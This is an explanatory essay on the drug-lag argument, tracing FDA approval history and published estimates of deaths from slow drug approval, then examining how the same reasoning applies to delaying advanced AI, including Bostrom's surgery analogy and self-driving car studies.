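# Does the drug-lag argument apply to delaying advanced AI?

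## What is drug lag, and how did it become an argument about AI?

Drug lag is how much later a useful medicine reaches patients than it could have, either because approval rules slow it down or because another country had it first. Since the 1970s, economists and pharmacologists have argued that this delay kills people, because patients die while a drug that would have saved them is still in trials or under review. Most of the argument concerns the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). In the 2020s, investors, columnists and at least one well-known philosopher began to make a similar argument about artificial intelligence (AI). They reason that if advanced AI would cure diseases, more people will die waiting for those cures if its development is slowed down.

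### The FDA and the 1962 amendments

A company needs approval from the FDA to sell a new drug in the United States. It tests the drug in animals, then in people, and sends the results to the agency, whose reviewers judge whether the drug is safe, well made and effective. This is a form of approval regulation, in which a product must pass tests and obtain a licence before release.

The agency acquired its powers piecemeal, usually after a disaster. Meadows (2006) traces the sequence in *Promoting Safe & Effective Drugs for 100 Years*, an article in the FDA's own magazine. The first federal drug law, passed in 1906, did not require companies to submit any information before they marketed a product. Then Elixir Sulfanilamide, a medicine containing a poisonous chemical related to antifreeze, killed 107 people, many of them children. In response, Congress passed a law in 1938 that required manufacturers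 to show a drug was safe before they sold it. The law still favoured release, because a company could sell the drug if the FDA did not object within 60 days.

Thalidomide ended that arrangement. Women in Europe, Canada and elsewhere took the sedative for morning sickness, and it caused thousands of birth defects. In the United States, FDA medical officer Frances Kelsey had refused to approve it because the safety data were too thin. The manufacturer had nevertheless given it to 1,200 American physicians, and the FDA's anniversary account, *Kefauver-Harris Amendments Revolutionized Drug Development*, links 17 births of deformed infants in the country to the drug. Congress passed the Kefauver-Harris amendments unanimously in October 1962.

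The amendments made two changes that matter for the drug-lag argument. First, manufacturers now had to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe, and the proof had to come from "adequate and well-controlled" clinical studies. Second, the FDA's silence no longer counted as approval. The agency had 180 days to consider an application, and a company could not sell the drug until the agency approved it.

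Critics noticed early that the 1962 remedy did not fit the thalidomide disaster, because the drug was unsafe and the main new requirement was a test of effectiveness. *Regulation and Drug Development*, by the pharmacologists Wardell and Lasagna, argued that the new requirements would not have prevented a tragedy like thalidomide even if they had been in force. The FDA's defenders point to a different problem that the law did address. Steven Galson, then head of the agency's drug centre, told Meadows that before 1962 many drugs on the market did not work for the uses on their labels.

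### What "drug lag" came to mean

Controlled trials take time, and critics could compare the United States with Britain, which had a more permissive system. Wardell (1973), in *Introduction of new therapeutic drugs in the United States and Great Britain*, compared the new drugs of 1962 to 1971 in both countries. Nearly four times as many had become available only in Britain as only in the United States. Of the drugs introduced in both countries at different dates, about twice as many had reached Britain first. The lag was largest in a few fields, including heart, stomach and respiratory drugs. According to an article in the Cato Institute's *Rx More Regulation or Better Therapies*, new medicines for high blood pressure kept appearing in Britain between 1963 and 1973, but the FDA approved none of them.

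The gap persisted. *The drug lag* (1989), an update covering 1977 to 1987, counted 114 drugs that appeared first in Britain and 41 that appeared first in the United States. Britain's lead averaged about five years, and the United States' about two and a half. *The drug lag issue* (1992), a literature review, found that most studies put Sweden and Norway alongside the United States among the slow countries, with Britain and West Germany the fastest.

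The 1992 review also shows that "drug lag" covers both drugs that arrive late and drugs that never arrive. Part of the delay is agency review, which averaged more than two and a half years in the early 1980s, but testing takes longer. Henninger's *Drug Lag* puts the typical time from earliest development to market at about twelve years. Henninger wrote most of the *Wall Street Journal*'s editorials on drug regulation in the 1980s, so he is a party to the dispute as well as a historian of it. In 1992 Congress kept the trial requirements but addressed the review time by charging companies fees that let the FDA hire more reviewers. The agency's goal for 2002 was to review new-drug applications within ten months.

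These comparisons measure the years between one country's approval of a drug and another's. Estimating how many deaths a delay caused requires further assumptions about how many patients would have taken the drug and how many of them it would have saved. Economists have made such estimates since the 1970s.

### Two errors and an invisible graveyard

Critics of the FDA describe its choices in a vocabulary that comes from statistics. In a drug trial the statistician starts from the assumption that the drug does nothing. A Type I error is to reject that assumption when it is true, and so to believe in a drug that does not work. A Type II error is to keep the assumption when it is false, and so to miss a drug that does. In the policy debate the terms have widened. A Type I error is letting through something harmful, and a Type II error is holding back something beneficial. (Some writers swap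 the labels. The economist Williams (2018), in *The Food and Drug Administration's Invisible Victims*, calls the delay of a good drug the Type I error.)

The swine flu vaccine of 1976 is a standard example of a Type I error. The FDA approved the vaccine, which prevented influenza but had a then-unknown side effect, a paralysis called Guillain-Barré syndrome. A think-tank post, NCPA's *FDA Interest vs Public Interest*, reports 532 cases, including 32 deaths.

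The usual example of a Type II error is the FDA's delay in approving beta blockers, which lower the risk to people who have already had a heart attack. According to Henninger, European doctors had them in 1967 and American doctors only in 1976, though other accounts put the American date at 1981. The FDA feared that long-term use might cause tumours and ordered long animal studies to find out. Critics replied that the drugs would have saved at least ten thousand lives a year in the meantime. Economists call this kind of loss a forgone benefit, meaning a good that people would have received without the delay. The drug lag in this case was a Type II error that lasted for years and ended when the FDA approved the drugs.

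An agency cannot eliminate both errors. For a trial of a given size, a stricter standard of proof makes a useless drug less likely to pass and a good one more likely to fail. A larger trial makes both errors less likely, but it usually takes longer and costs more, and patients outside the trial go without the drug until it is over.

Critics also claim that the agency will lean toward delay. *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay* illustrates this with a thought experiment about a boy called Tommy. If a newly approved drug kills him, reporters interview his parents, and people blame the company and the officials who approved it. If he dies of a disease that an unapproved drug would have cured, his parents and his doctor probably never learn that the drug existed. Henry Miller, a physician who worked at the FDA from 1979 to 1994, gave a real example. His team was ready to recommend approval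 of recombinant human insulin four months after the application came in. His supervisor agreed that the evidence was compelling but refused to sign, telling him to "think how bad it will look that we approved the drug so quickly."

The phrase for Tommy's second death is the "invisible graveyard", and its best-known user is Alex Tabarrok, an economist at George Mason University. In *A Deadly Caution* (2015), an essay for the Foundation for Economic Education, he wrote that the victims of a bad drug are at least partly identifiable and newspapers run stories about them, whereas nobody sees the people who die for want of a good drug. He may not have coined the phrase, since Truth on the Market's *Making Sure New Medicines Are Safe, Effective, and Approved Quickly* (2023) credits it to Bartley Madden. Tabarrok's essay also points out that doctors and researchers keep watching a drug after approval,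 so they find and correct Type I errors, but a mistaken rejection usually goes undiscovered.

Deaths during drug approval delays have occasionally drawn public attention. In October 1988 AIDS activists gathered outside the FDA's headquarters, chanting "No more deaths!" to protest its slow approval of drugs against the disease. The agency had approved one such drug, AZT, in record time the year before, although it was highly toxic. During the Covid pandemic Tabarrok kept a public count of deaths. In one entry, which he repeated in Marginal Revolution's *The Invisible Graveyard is Invisible No More* (2021), he reported that 14,696 Americans had died of Covid since Pfizer asked the FDA to authorise its vaccine. That figure includes every Covid death in the interval. Earlier authorisation would have saved fewer people than that, since doses take time to distribute and to work.

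### The step from medicines to AI

Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, made the best-known statement of the argument as applied to AI in his October 2023 essay, the "Techno-Optimist Manifesto". *Marc Andreessen just dropped a 'Techno-Optimist Manifesto'* (Jones, 2023) reports that he wrote that any deceleration of AI "will cost lives", and that a death is "a form of murder" if AI could have prevented it but people stopped that AI from existing. TechSpot's *Marc Andreessen publishes manifesto* lists car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire among the causes of death he expected AI to fix, so his claim extended beyond medicine.

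That passage makes the causal claim that slower AI means more deaths and the moral claim that causing those deaths is a form of murder. The moral claim goes further than most critics of the FDA went. Tabarrok's 2021 post quotes a scientist, Mina, saying that the agency was "inadvertently killing people" by holding up Covid tests, whereas murder implies intent, or at least a responsibility as heavy as a killer's. A reviewer at 404 Media, in *Marc Andreesen Manifesto Says AI Regulation Is a Form of Murder*, complained that the manifesto attacked a straw man, since most reasonable people like technology well enough in the abstract.

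Other writers stay closer to the original drug case by considering AI that is itself a medical product. Kevin Frazier, a fellow in AI and law at the University of Texas, tells a story, which he says is fiction, about a start-up in 2028 whose model spots pancreatic cancer six months before the best radiologists can. A state law requires an annual bias audit by outside experts, but there are too few of them. The start-up loses its funding, and thousands of Americans go without the test.

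The dispute became more pressing in September 2026. The Week's *Tech leaders, lawmakers call for AI slowdown* reports that Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, called for an industry-wide slowdown in development, and that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk quickly agreed. Townhall's column *If Whoever Wins AI Wins, Why Are We Preventing It* (2026) answered with a plain version of the drug-lag argument, that a slowdown could harm patients through missed insights and late diagnoses. The column distinguishes medical tools from the general-purpose models that alarmed Amodei, and notes that the FDA had already authorised 1,614 medical devices that use AI by June 2026. A proposal from the same year would vet AI models before release, much as the FDA vets drugs.

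Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who has written about the dangers of advanced AI for more than two decades, took the argument to its largest scale in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). The paper considers AI far more capable than people, which Bostrom expects could cure all diseases and reverse ageing. He compares the decision to build it to that of a patient with advanced coronary artery disease who is considering bypass surgery. The operation could kill the patient at once, but if it succeeds, the patient gains many years of better health. Without it, the chance of dying on any given day is small, but it adds up, and the patient can expect to live only some months more. Opponents of building such AI often compare the attempt to Russian roulette, which Bostrom thinks is wrong because it assumes that the person who declines to play is safe.

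In the analogy, the disease is ordinary mortality. About 170,000 people die every day, and everyone now alive is on course to die too, so Bostrom thinks no choice is free of risk. Waiting for a better surgeon corresponds to delaying AI while researchers make it safer, but people keep dying during the delay. Bostrom models mathematically how long to wait, counting only the interests of people who already exist.

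The two kinds of error carry over to AI as follows.

| | Beneficial in fact | Harmful in fact |
|---|---|---|
| Released now | Correct decision | Type I error: patients take a bad drug, or an AI system causes a catastrophe |
| Held back | Type II error: patients wait for a good drug, or people wait for an AI system that would have been safe | Correct decision |

Neither an FDA reviewer deciding on a drug nor a government considering a pause in AI knows which column applies.

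### The argument in five premises

Andreessen, Frazier and Bostrom mean different things by AI and acknowledge different degrees of danger from it. The full drug-lag argument, as it carries over from medicines to AI, has five premises.

1. The technology would prevent many deaths. Wardell could point to medicines that British doctors were already prescribing. For AI the claim is a forecast, and it ranges from better cancer detection to the end of ageing.

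2. Delay postpones that benefit. While people wait they go on dying of ordinary causes, at a rate called background mortality, and some of them would have lived if the technology had come sooner.

3. The deaths can be estimated. In the simplest version, a technology that would prevent *d* deaths a year, delayed by *T* years, has a forgone benefit of *d* × *T* deaths.

4. The harm of moving early is smaller than the harm of moving late, or else people can correct it. With drugs, the critics say both: a bad medicine injures some of those who take it, and then doctors report the injuries and the medicine comes off the market.

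5. Those who decide give the deaths from delay too little weight. The victims of haste have names and grieving families who know what happened, and the victims of delay mostly do not.

The first three premises give an estimate of the lives lost to delay. That estimate can't show whether a delay is too long until it is weighed against the harm of moving early, which premise 4 addresses. Premise 5 is about institutions. If it is true, officials will keep choosing too much delay even when they know the numbers, which is why critics of the FDA have wanted to change its rules and not just its staff.

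Drugs and AI differ most over premise 4. The swine flu vaccine killed 32 people, but the survivors could learn from the mistake. The AI catastrophe that worries Bostrom's opponents would kill everyone or permanently ruin civilisation's prospects, so nobody could put it right afterwards. Bostrom's surgery analogy allows for this, since a patient who dies on the operating table cannot correct the mistake either. His case for surgery depends instead on how likely the operation is to kill, how much life the patient stands to gain, and the claim that the untreated disease is also fatal.

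## How were the deaths from slow drug approval counted?

The first influential estimate of the 1962 amendments' cost was in dollars. In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), Sam Peltzman compared the new drugs that reached Americans after the law with those he thought would have reached them without it. Other critics counted lives lost, starting from particular drugs that were available to doctors abroad but not in the United States.

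### The drugs that never appeared

Companies introduced about 41 new chemical entities (drugs with a single formula that nobody had sold before) a year in the United States between 1951 and 1962, and 16 a year between 1963 and 1970. To work out how much of that fall the law had caused, Peltzman had to forecast how many companies would have introduced without it.

He assumed that companies want a larger stock of drug formulas when they expect a larger market, and that each year they close part of the gap between the stock they want and the stock they have. His equation was

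*n* = *a* + *bX* + *cP* − *kN*

where *n* is the number of new drugs in a year, *X* measures prescriptions sold and *P* spending on doctors' services (both about two years earlier, when companies were making their plans), and *N* is the number of formulas they had already developed. He fitted the equation to the years 1948 to 1962, where it explained 80% of the variation in *n*, and ran it forward. It gave 41 new drugs a year for the period after 1962. He attributed the whole shortfall of 25 drugs a year to the amendments.

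He then put a dollar value on the shortfall using consumer surplus, the difference between what buyers would have been willing to pay and what they did pay. He estimated how much buyers valued new drugs by comparing the drugs' prices and market shares across dozens of types of treatment. The drugs introduced in a single year gave consumers a surplus of about $52 million a year before the law and $10 million a year after it. The loss of $42 million would recur every year that the missing drugs would have been in use. At a discount rate of 10%, a permanent loss of $42 million a year has a present value of $420 million.

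Peltzman then had to subtract the money that the law saved by keeping useless drugs off the market. He reasoned that if salesmen had been fooling doctors before 1962, doctors would have found out and stopped prescribing the useless drugs, so sales of new drugs would have dropped within a few years of launch. But drugs introduced in 1960–62 held 8.3% of their markets both one year and three years after launch. He estimated that useless drugs wasted $0.4 million in the first year. After subtracting this and allowing for changes in demand, he concluded that the amendments cost consumers $330 million to $400 million a year, about as much as a 5 to 10% tax on prescriptions.

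The article counts no deaths as either costs or benefits, and it leaves out drug safety. Its result also depends heavily on the forecast. In *The Safety and Efficacy of New Drug Approval*, Gieringer (1985) agreed with Peltzman that regulation cost more than it saved, but doubted that the law explained the whole fall in new drugs. The fall began some months before the amendments took effect, and foreign countries saw a similar one. Companies may also have become more careful voluntarily, because the thalidomide disaster had made the public demand safer drugs.

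Peltzman partly answered this by comparing the United States with Britain. In 1960–61 the United States introduced 1.13 times as many new drugs as Britain, but in 1966–71 only 0.52 times as many. A worldwide shortage of ideas would not have changed that ratio, and alarm over thalidomide should have been at least as strong in Britain, where the drug had been on sale. The comparison makes it likely that American regulation had a large effect, but it cannot confirm the figure of 25 drugs a year, which comes from an equation fitted to only fifteen annual observations.

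Another objection is that drug sales are a poor measure of health. Gieringer pointed out that worthless patent medicines had often sold very well. Peltzman had tried to address this by checking his results against expert opinion, including that of the American Medical Association. According to *Peltzman Revisited* (Mulligan, 2021), Peltzman found that drugs the association rated ineffective lost market share after launch but made up a slightly larger share of sales after the law than before it. That is evidence that the FDA was not screening out bad drugs very well. This evidence does not help convert the dollars into deaths because, as Mulligan notes, nobody knows which diseases the missing drugs would have treated.

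### Beta blockers and the basic formula

Comparisons with other countries avoid this problem, because doctors somewhere are already using the drugs. According to Wardell's *More Regulation or Better Therapies?*, the United States was the 41st country to approve lithium for mania, the 51st to approve the tuberculosis drug rifampin and the 106th to approve the antibacterial co-trimoxazole.

The same 1979 article contains the critics' figure of at least 10,000 lives a year for beta blockers. Wardell meant only the drug practolol, and assumed that American doctors would use it optimally.

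The simple product of yearly deaths and years of delay needs one more term here:

deaths from delay = *L* × *T* × *s*

*L* is the number of deaths the drug would prevent each year if every suitable patient took it, *T* is the delay in years, and *s* is the share of suitable patients who would take it.

Gieringer estimated the deaths from the delay in approving timolol, another beta blocker. The FDA had approved its first beta blocker, propranolol, in 1968, but only for limited uses. It did not approve one for preventing second heart attacks until November 1981, when it approved timolol. This helps to explain why writers give such different dates for the end of the delay. The FDA itself estimated that timolol could save 6,500 to 10,000 lives a year. At that rate, about 4,000 to 5,800 people died in the seven months between the publication of the decisive trial and the drug's approval. Gieringer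 then counted from 1974, when, according to Wardell, there was already clinical evidence for beta blockers. That makes the delay seven years and the toll 45,000 to 70,000 deaths.

Gieringer in effect set *s* at 100%. For comparison, he reports that 11.9% of Americans with high blood pressure had it under control in the early 1960s, when suitable drugs were already on sale, and about 45% did after a public education campaign in the 1970s. The table applies those shares to timolol as an illustration.

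| Share of suitable patients treated | Seven-month delay | Seven-year delay |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3,800–5,800 deaths | 45,500–70,000 deaths |
| 45% | 1,700–2,600 deaths | 20,500–31,500 deaths |
| 11.9% | 450–690 deaths | 5,400–8,300 deaths |

The right share to use is usually the one a drug finally reaches, not the small one from the first months after approval, when few doctors have tried it. *Deadly Overcaution*, an essay by the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, explains why. A delay pushes the whole growth of a drug's use back by *T* years. Patients lose little at the start, but they keep losing as use grows, because it stays *T* years behind where it would have been. The total loss approaches *L* × *T* times the final share. This argument works only if use starts growing at approval. Use of blood-pressure drugs stayed low for over a decade and then rose because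 of the education campaign. If the campaign would have come when it did anyway, approving those drugs a year sooner would have added only one more year at the low share.

The length of the delay is even more doubtful. The FDA had complete evidence during the seven months it spent deciding, but for most of the seven years researchers were still producing the evidence, and some of that work would have been necessary under any rules. American doctors could also have prescribed propranolol, which was already on the market, to heart attack patients. Gieringer replies that doctors are reluctant to use a drug for a purpose the FDA has not approved. This is probably true, but it means that doctors' habits account for some of the deaths.

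Practolol also damaged the eyes of some British patients, among other harms, and its maker took it off general sale in 1975. Gieringer's list of drug accidents includes about 1,000 practolol claims in Britain, some 100 severe. Doctors discovered the side effects only after patients there had taken the drug for a combined 250,000 years. Wardell knew this when he made his estimate. He thought the harm was small and controllable, and that patients at risk of a fatal heart attack would accept it. If the figure of 10,000 lives a year is anywhere near right, he had a point. Still, the FDA's defenders could fairly say that caution had spared Americans a drug with a serious hidden defect, and the case for beta blockers is stronger when made with timolol.

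The Competitive Enterprise Institute proposed doing the same calculation for every new drug. The better of its two examples is streptokinase, which dissolves blood clots. About 700,000 Americans a year were hospitalized with heart attacks, and 9% of them died there. Streptokinase cut those deaths by 18%, which works out to about 11,000 lives a year, or 22,000 over the two years the FDA took to approve it for injection into a vein. The other example is misoprostol, which prevents stomach ulcers in people who take aspirin and similar painkillers. Such ulcers killed 10,000 to 20,000 people a year, misoprostol prevented 94% of them, and the review took nine and a half months, which gives the essay's estimate of 8,000 to 15,000 deaths.

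Trials had shown that streptokinase reduced deaths. For misoprostol, the essay starts from a reduction in ulcers and assumes that deaths would fall in the same proportion and that everyone at risk would take the drug. It concedes that the second assumption may be false. The essay also criticises an FDA committee for asking whether TPA, a newer clot-dissolving drug, made patients live longer as well as whether it dissolved clots. A footnote mentions a study that cast doubt on whether TPA was any better than streptokinase.

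### Lives lost to delay against lives lost to bad drugs

None of these sums includes the people a slow agency protects. Gieringer tried to estimate both the harms and the benefits of American drug regulation as a whole.

To estimate the deaths caused by delay, Gieringer took eleven diseases that new drugs had helped to control, such as stroke, pneumonia and polio, and estimated how much of the fall in mortality between 1950 and 1977 was due to drugs. His estimate was 50 to 102 fewer deaths a year per 100,000 people. In a country of about 200 million, that is 100,000 to 204,000 fewer deaths a year by the end of the period, which means annual deaths fell by an average of 37,000 to 76,000 each decade. If every new drug had come a year late, this improvement would also have come a year late, and 37,000 to 76,000 more people would have died per decade. FDA reviews of important drugs took 8 to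 19 months. Gieringer scaled the figures by those times and left tuberculosis out of the low ones because its main drugs dated from the 1940s. This gave a range of 21,000 to 120,000 lives lost per decade.

His estimate of how much the drugs had reduced deaths was mostly what he called a "best guess", made after talking to medical experts. He could check the guess for stroke. People with high blood pressure suffered 85% of strokes, treatment cut their risk by a factor of three or four, and a further 35 to 50% of them had got their blood pressure under control since 1950. Together, these figures imply a fall in stroke deaths of 21 to 30%, which agrees with his guess.

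A larger weakness, which Gieringer acknowledged, is that the FDA had approved most of these drugs before 1962, when its delays were short. His range therefore estimates how many deaths delays of 8 to 19 months would cause if new drugs kept improving health as fast as they had between 1950 and 1977, not how many people the amendments actually killed.

To estimate the harm that strict rules prevented, Gieringer collected drug accidents from around the world that killed or disabled at least 100 people. Three disasters of the 1960s dominate the list. Thalidomide had more than 10,000 victims, concentrated asthma inhalers killed about 3,500 children in Britain and elsewhere, and the diarrhoea drug clioquinol crippled or blinded thousands of people in Japan. Other developed countries had looser rules than the United States and a worse record, so he used the difference to measure the benefit of strict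 rules. He estimated that at those countries' rate, the United States would have had about 1,000 more deaths and 8,000 more disabling injuries in thirty years. He rounded this up to 5,000 casualties per decade, with 10,000 as the worst case.

On Gieringer's figures, delay killed at least twice as many people as it protected, and perhaps twenty-four times as many. This ratio understates the harm from delay, because most of the casualties that regulation prevented were injuries, while all of the losses from delay were deaths. Gieringer also left out the nonfatal strokes and illnesses that earlier drugs would have prevented. But he counted the harm from drugs using a list of known accidents, which weakens his conclusion because such a list can miss many deaths. Doctors noticed the harm from thalidomide because babies born with severely malformed limbs are rare. A drug that slightly raised the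 risk of something common, such as a heart attack, could kill far more people without ever appearing on the list.

### User fees, faster reviews and Vioxx

The user-fee law of 1992 gave economists a natural experiment. In return for the fees, the FDA agreed to meet deadlines. As a result, many drugs reached patients sooner than they would have under the old system. In *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA*, Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008) estimated what the extra speed was worth. They used sales figures to calculate how much consumers and companies gained from having drugs on the market earlier, and drugs that were later withdrawn to estimate the harm.

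They found a gain equivalent to 140,000 to 310,000 life-years (one life-year is one year of life for one person) and a loss of at most about 56,000. They called the loss an extreme upper bound because they blamed the law for every withdrawal and assumed that no patient had benefited from the withdrawn drugs. An earlier version, *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA* (Philipson, Berndt and colleagues, 2005), gives a gain of 180,000 to 310,000 life-years, and people still quote that range.

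The life-years lost are an estimate of harm to patients, but the life-years gained are converted from money. Their range is exactly the total economic gain, $14 billion to $31 billion, divided by $100,000 per life-year. Between a third and a half of that gain is extra profit for drug companies. The comparison also depends on the dollar value assigned to a life-year. Philipson and Sun put the cost of reduced safety at no more than $5.6 billion to $16.6 billion, which is roughly the value of 56,000 life-years at $100,000 and at $300,000 each. At $300,000, the same economic gain is equivalent to only 47,000 to 103,000 life-years, and the low end of that range is below the upper bound of 56,000 life-years lost.

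The upper bound turned out to be too low. One of the withdrawn drugs was Vioxx, an arthritis painkiller that Merck introduced in 1999 and withdrew in 2004 because it caused heart attacks. Philipson and colleagues counted 1,349 deaths from Vioxx, using reports that doctors, patients and companies had sent to the FDA. People report only a fraction of side effects, and they are especially unlikely to report a heart attack in an elderly patient who might have had one anyway. In a 2005 paper in *The Lancet*, Graham and colleagues compared the medical records of Californians who took Vioxx with those of people who took other painkillers. They estimated that the drug had caused 88,000 to 140,000 serious heart attacks nationwide. With 44% of these fatal, that is about 39,000 to 62,000 deaths. If each victim lost 16 years, as Philipson and colleagues had assumed, Vioxx alone caused the loss of between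 630,000 and a million life-years, more than twice the largest estimate of the gain from faster review.

Sandra Kweder, an FDA official, objected that these were "not real deaths" because they came from a mathematical model. They did, but so do the deaths from drug lag. A better objection is that the FDA might have approved Vioxx under the old system too, only later. Vioxx was on the market for about five years, so if faster review put it on sale one year sooner, the law would be responsible for roughly a fifth of the toll, or 125,000 to 200,000 life-years. The harm from this one drug would then be about as large as the low estimate of the gain from all the others.

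Deadlines may also have changed what the FDA decided, not just when it decided. Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist, and his colleagues found that drugs approved shortly before a deadline had more safety problems afterwards than drugs approved at other times. If hurried reviewers approved drugs they would otherwise have questioned, the law is more to blame for the unsafe ones than it would be if it had only changed approval dates.

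### Mulligan's vaccine example

Mulligan returned to Peltzman's question using cases where the benefit was easier to identify. One was generic drugs, copies of medicines whose patents have expired. Doctors already know that the original works, so slow approval cannot protect anyone from a useless formula. After the FDA began to prioritize competition in 2017, its approvals rose from 54 a month to 73, and drug prices fell by 1.5% relative to other prices over two years. Mulligan's model implies that the second and third generic competitors do the most good. The first may even do net harm, because it lowers prices only a little while taking profit from the inventor, which discourages new drugs.

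The other case was a Covid vaccine, where the disease and the number of people dying of it were already known. Mulligan multiplied 500,000 American deaths a year by the 90% that a vaccine would prevent and by a delay of half a year, which he chose as a convenient unit, to get 225,000 deaths. Like Gieringer's calculation for timolol, this assumes that everyone at risk would take the vaccine, and Mulligan himself observes that many people did not.

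Mulligan valued the 225,000 deaths at $2.1 million each, or $0.47 trillion in total. American economists more often use about $10 million per death. He used a lower figure because the people who died of Covid were mostly old or ill and had on average about 4 healthy years left, compared with 19 for the general population. (Both figures adjust for quality of life and give less weight to later years.) A count of deaths does not show this difference, but by his figures the 225,000 deaths represent about 0.9 million years of healthy life, and the same number spread evenly over the population would represent 4.3 million.

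He also made a broader estimate that included what people gave up to avoid infection while they waited, such as schooling and work. That brought the cost of a six-month delay to between $0.7 trillion and $2 trillion. The result depends mainly on how much of this activity a vaccine would have restored, which he had to assume.

### What made the counts possible

These estimates had faults, but they were based on measured quantities. The most important was the drug's effect. Trials established how many deaths timolol and streptokinase prevented, and everything else in the formula multiplies that number. Without a trial, the deaths from a delay couldn't be counted. Wardell describes how an FDA reviewer in 1969 stopped the drug company Squibb from testing whether aspirin prevents further heart attacks, and the government began a $16 million study of the same question five years later. In the meantime,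 nobody could say how many lives aspirin would have saved, because the delay had held up the evidence as well as the treatment.

Critics could also compare the United States with other countries. They measured the lag from the dates when drugs became available in Britain, and they could see what happened to British patients who got the drugs first. The FDA, too, could learn from countries that approved drugs sooner. Gieringer thought the agency might well have approved thalidomide in the end if reports of deformed babies had not arrived from Europe, since researchers who later gave the drug to animals missed its effects in 13 of 22 experiments. In later decades the FDA often approved new drugs before European regulators did, which weakens the old complaint about drug lag and also means that American patients are more often the first to discover the side effects.

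There were also many separate drugs, so Peltzman could compare yearly totals before and after 1962, and Gieringer could average over eleven diseases and thirty years of accidents. A mistake about any one drug would not necessarily ruin the result. Averages are less reliable when a few cases account for most of the harm. For example, an estimate of drug harm made in 1998 would have missed Vioxx, which could have dominated an estimate made in 2005.

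Finally, the harms came to light and people could stop them, though this sometimes took a long time. The hormone DES caused cancer in daughters of women who had taken it in pregnancy, and nearly a generation passed before anyone knew. The harm from Vioxx came to light after five years, and Graham and colleagues could then estimate how many people the drug had killed.

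## How many lives would a delay of advanced AI cost?

Economists who counted deaths from slow drug approval could start from a trial that measured how many lives a drug saved. Nobody has run such a trial of advanced AI, so estimates of how many people would die because of a delay usually start from the total number of deaths. Bostrom puts this at 170,000 a day, or about 62 million a year. If AI would have prevented all of them, each year of delay would result in about 62 million deaths.

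### From 62 million deaths to a usable estimate

That figure is an upper limit, because AI would have to end all deaths, including those from accidents and murder, in every country as soon as it arrived. Even in Bostrom's model, people still die after AI succeeds, at about the rate of healthy 20-year-olds today. In a world of 8 billion people, that would mean nearly 6 million deaths a year.

A more careful estimate has the same form as the one for drugs:

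deaths from delay = 62 million × *f* × *T*

Here *f* is the share of deaths that only the delayed AI would prevent, and *T* is the number of years its benefits are delayed. Nobody knows either number, and both are easy to overestimate.

To estimate *f*, one would start with the share of deaths that AI could ever prevent and subtract those that medicine would prevent without it. Drugs greatly reduced deaths from stroke and pneumonia between 1950 and 1977, for example, without AI. One would also subtract the deaths that existing AI systems will prevent, because a company can delay its next model and keep offering its current one. Doctors and scientists may take years to find all the uses of existing models.

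The number of lives lost to a delay also depends on when the benefit would come. Suppose AI would produce a cure for some disease in 2040, and a year's delay moves the cure to 2041. The delay kills the people who die of the disease during that extra year. People who die of it today would have died either way, though the slogan about 170,000 deaths a day implies that the delay kills them. If ordinary research would have found the same cure in 2050, even a permanent ban on AI could cause at most ten years of deaths from that disease.

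Since *f* is unknown, it is best to try a range of values. If AI eventually prevents 1% of deaths, a year of delay results in about 620,000 additional deaths. The number rises to 6.2 million if AI prevents 10% of deaths, and to 62 million if it prevents all of them. Even the lowest estimate is about eighteen times the number of people who died on American roads in 2015.

In the 1% and 10% cases, preventing a death mostly means postponing it. If AI cures someone's cancer, they will still die later of something else, unless AI also stops ageing. Life-years therefore measure the loss better than deaths do, and the number lost depends on who would have been saved. If each person loses 4 healthy years, like the Covid victims in Mulligan's example, 6.2 million deaths are a loss of 25 million healthy years. If each loses 19, the figure for the average American, the total is 118 million.

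### Why a year's delay costs a year of the full benefit

AI would probably save few lives in its first year, before many hospitals were using it. A one-year delay would still result in far more deaths than that, because it would also push back the benefits of every later year, as delaying a drug does when its use is growing.

In the 10% case, if the benefit grows evenly over ten years, AI prevents 0.62 million deaths in the first year, 1.24 million in the second, and so on up to 6.2 million in the tenth year and every year after that. If this whole schedule starts a year later, AI prevents 0.62 million fewer deaths in each of the first ten years. That adds up to 6.2 million deaths, which is one year of the full benefit.

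Fewer lives are lost if later progress catches up. In the same example, if AI medicine were back on its original path after five years, the loss would stop at 3.1 million. Progress could catch up because biologists would keep collecting data and engineers would keep building faster chips during the delay, so AI developers would have more to work with when they resumed. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gives an example from modelling by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. If a company postponed one pretraining run (the first stage of training a large model) by six weeks but continued its other research, the project's median estimate is that dangerous capabilities would arrive only two or three days later. Lifland thinks this slightly underestimates the delay. Still, pausing one part of the work can delay progress by much less than the length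 of the pause.

### Self-driving cars

Among uses of AI, the drug-lag method of counting deaths from delay applies most directly to driving. The number of road deaths is known, and researchers can compare the crash rates of driverless cars and human drivers in the same cities. Like a bad drug, a dangerous driverless car harms a limited number of people before somebody notices, and its operator can take it off the road.

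Officials were asking the drug-lag question about driverless cars a decade ago. *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives*, published by the think tank RAND, quotes Mark Rosekind, then the head of the US road-safety agency, who said in 2016 that 35,200 people had died on American roads the year before and asked how many more would die if the country waited for perfect cars. The RAND researchers Nidhi Kalra and David Groves tried to answer him in the report *The Enemy of Good*. According to *Estimating the Cost of Waiting for Nearly Perfect Automated Vehicles*, they compared 500 scenarios for how driverless cars might arrive, spread and improve.

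Kalra and Groves compared a policy of allowing autonomous vehicles onto the market when they are 10% safer than the average human driver with policies of waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save "hundreds of thousands" of lives* reports that the 10% policy could prevent thousands of deaths over 15 years and possibly hundreds of thousands over 30. In the long run, it saved more lives than waiting under every combination of conditions that Kalra and Groves tried.

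Part of that advantage comes from the assumption that self-driving cars improve faster once they are on the road. Under that assumption, waiting causes extra deaths both because people go on driving themselves and because the cars improve more slowly. If engineers could improve the cars just as quickly in simulators and on test tracks, waiting would cause fewer extra deaths.

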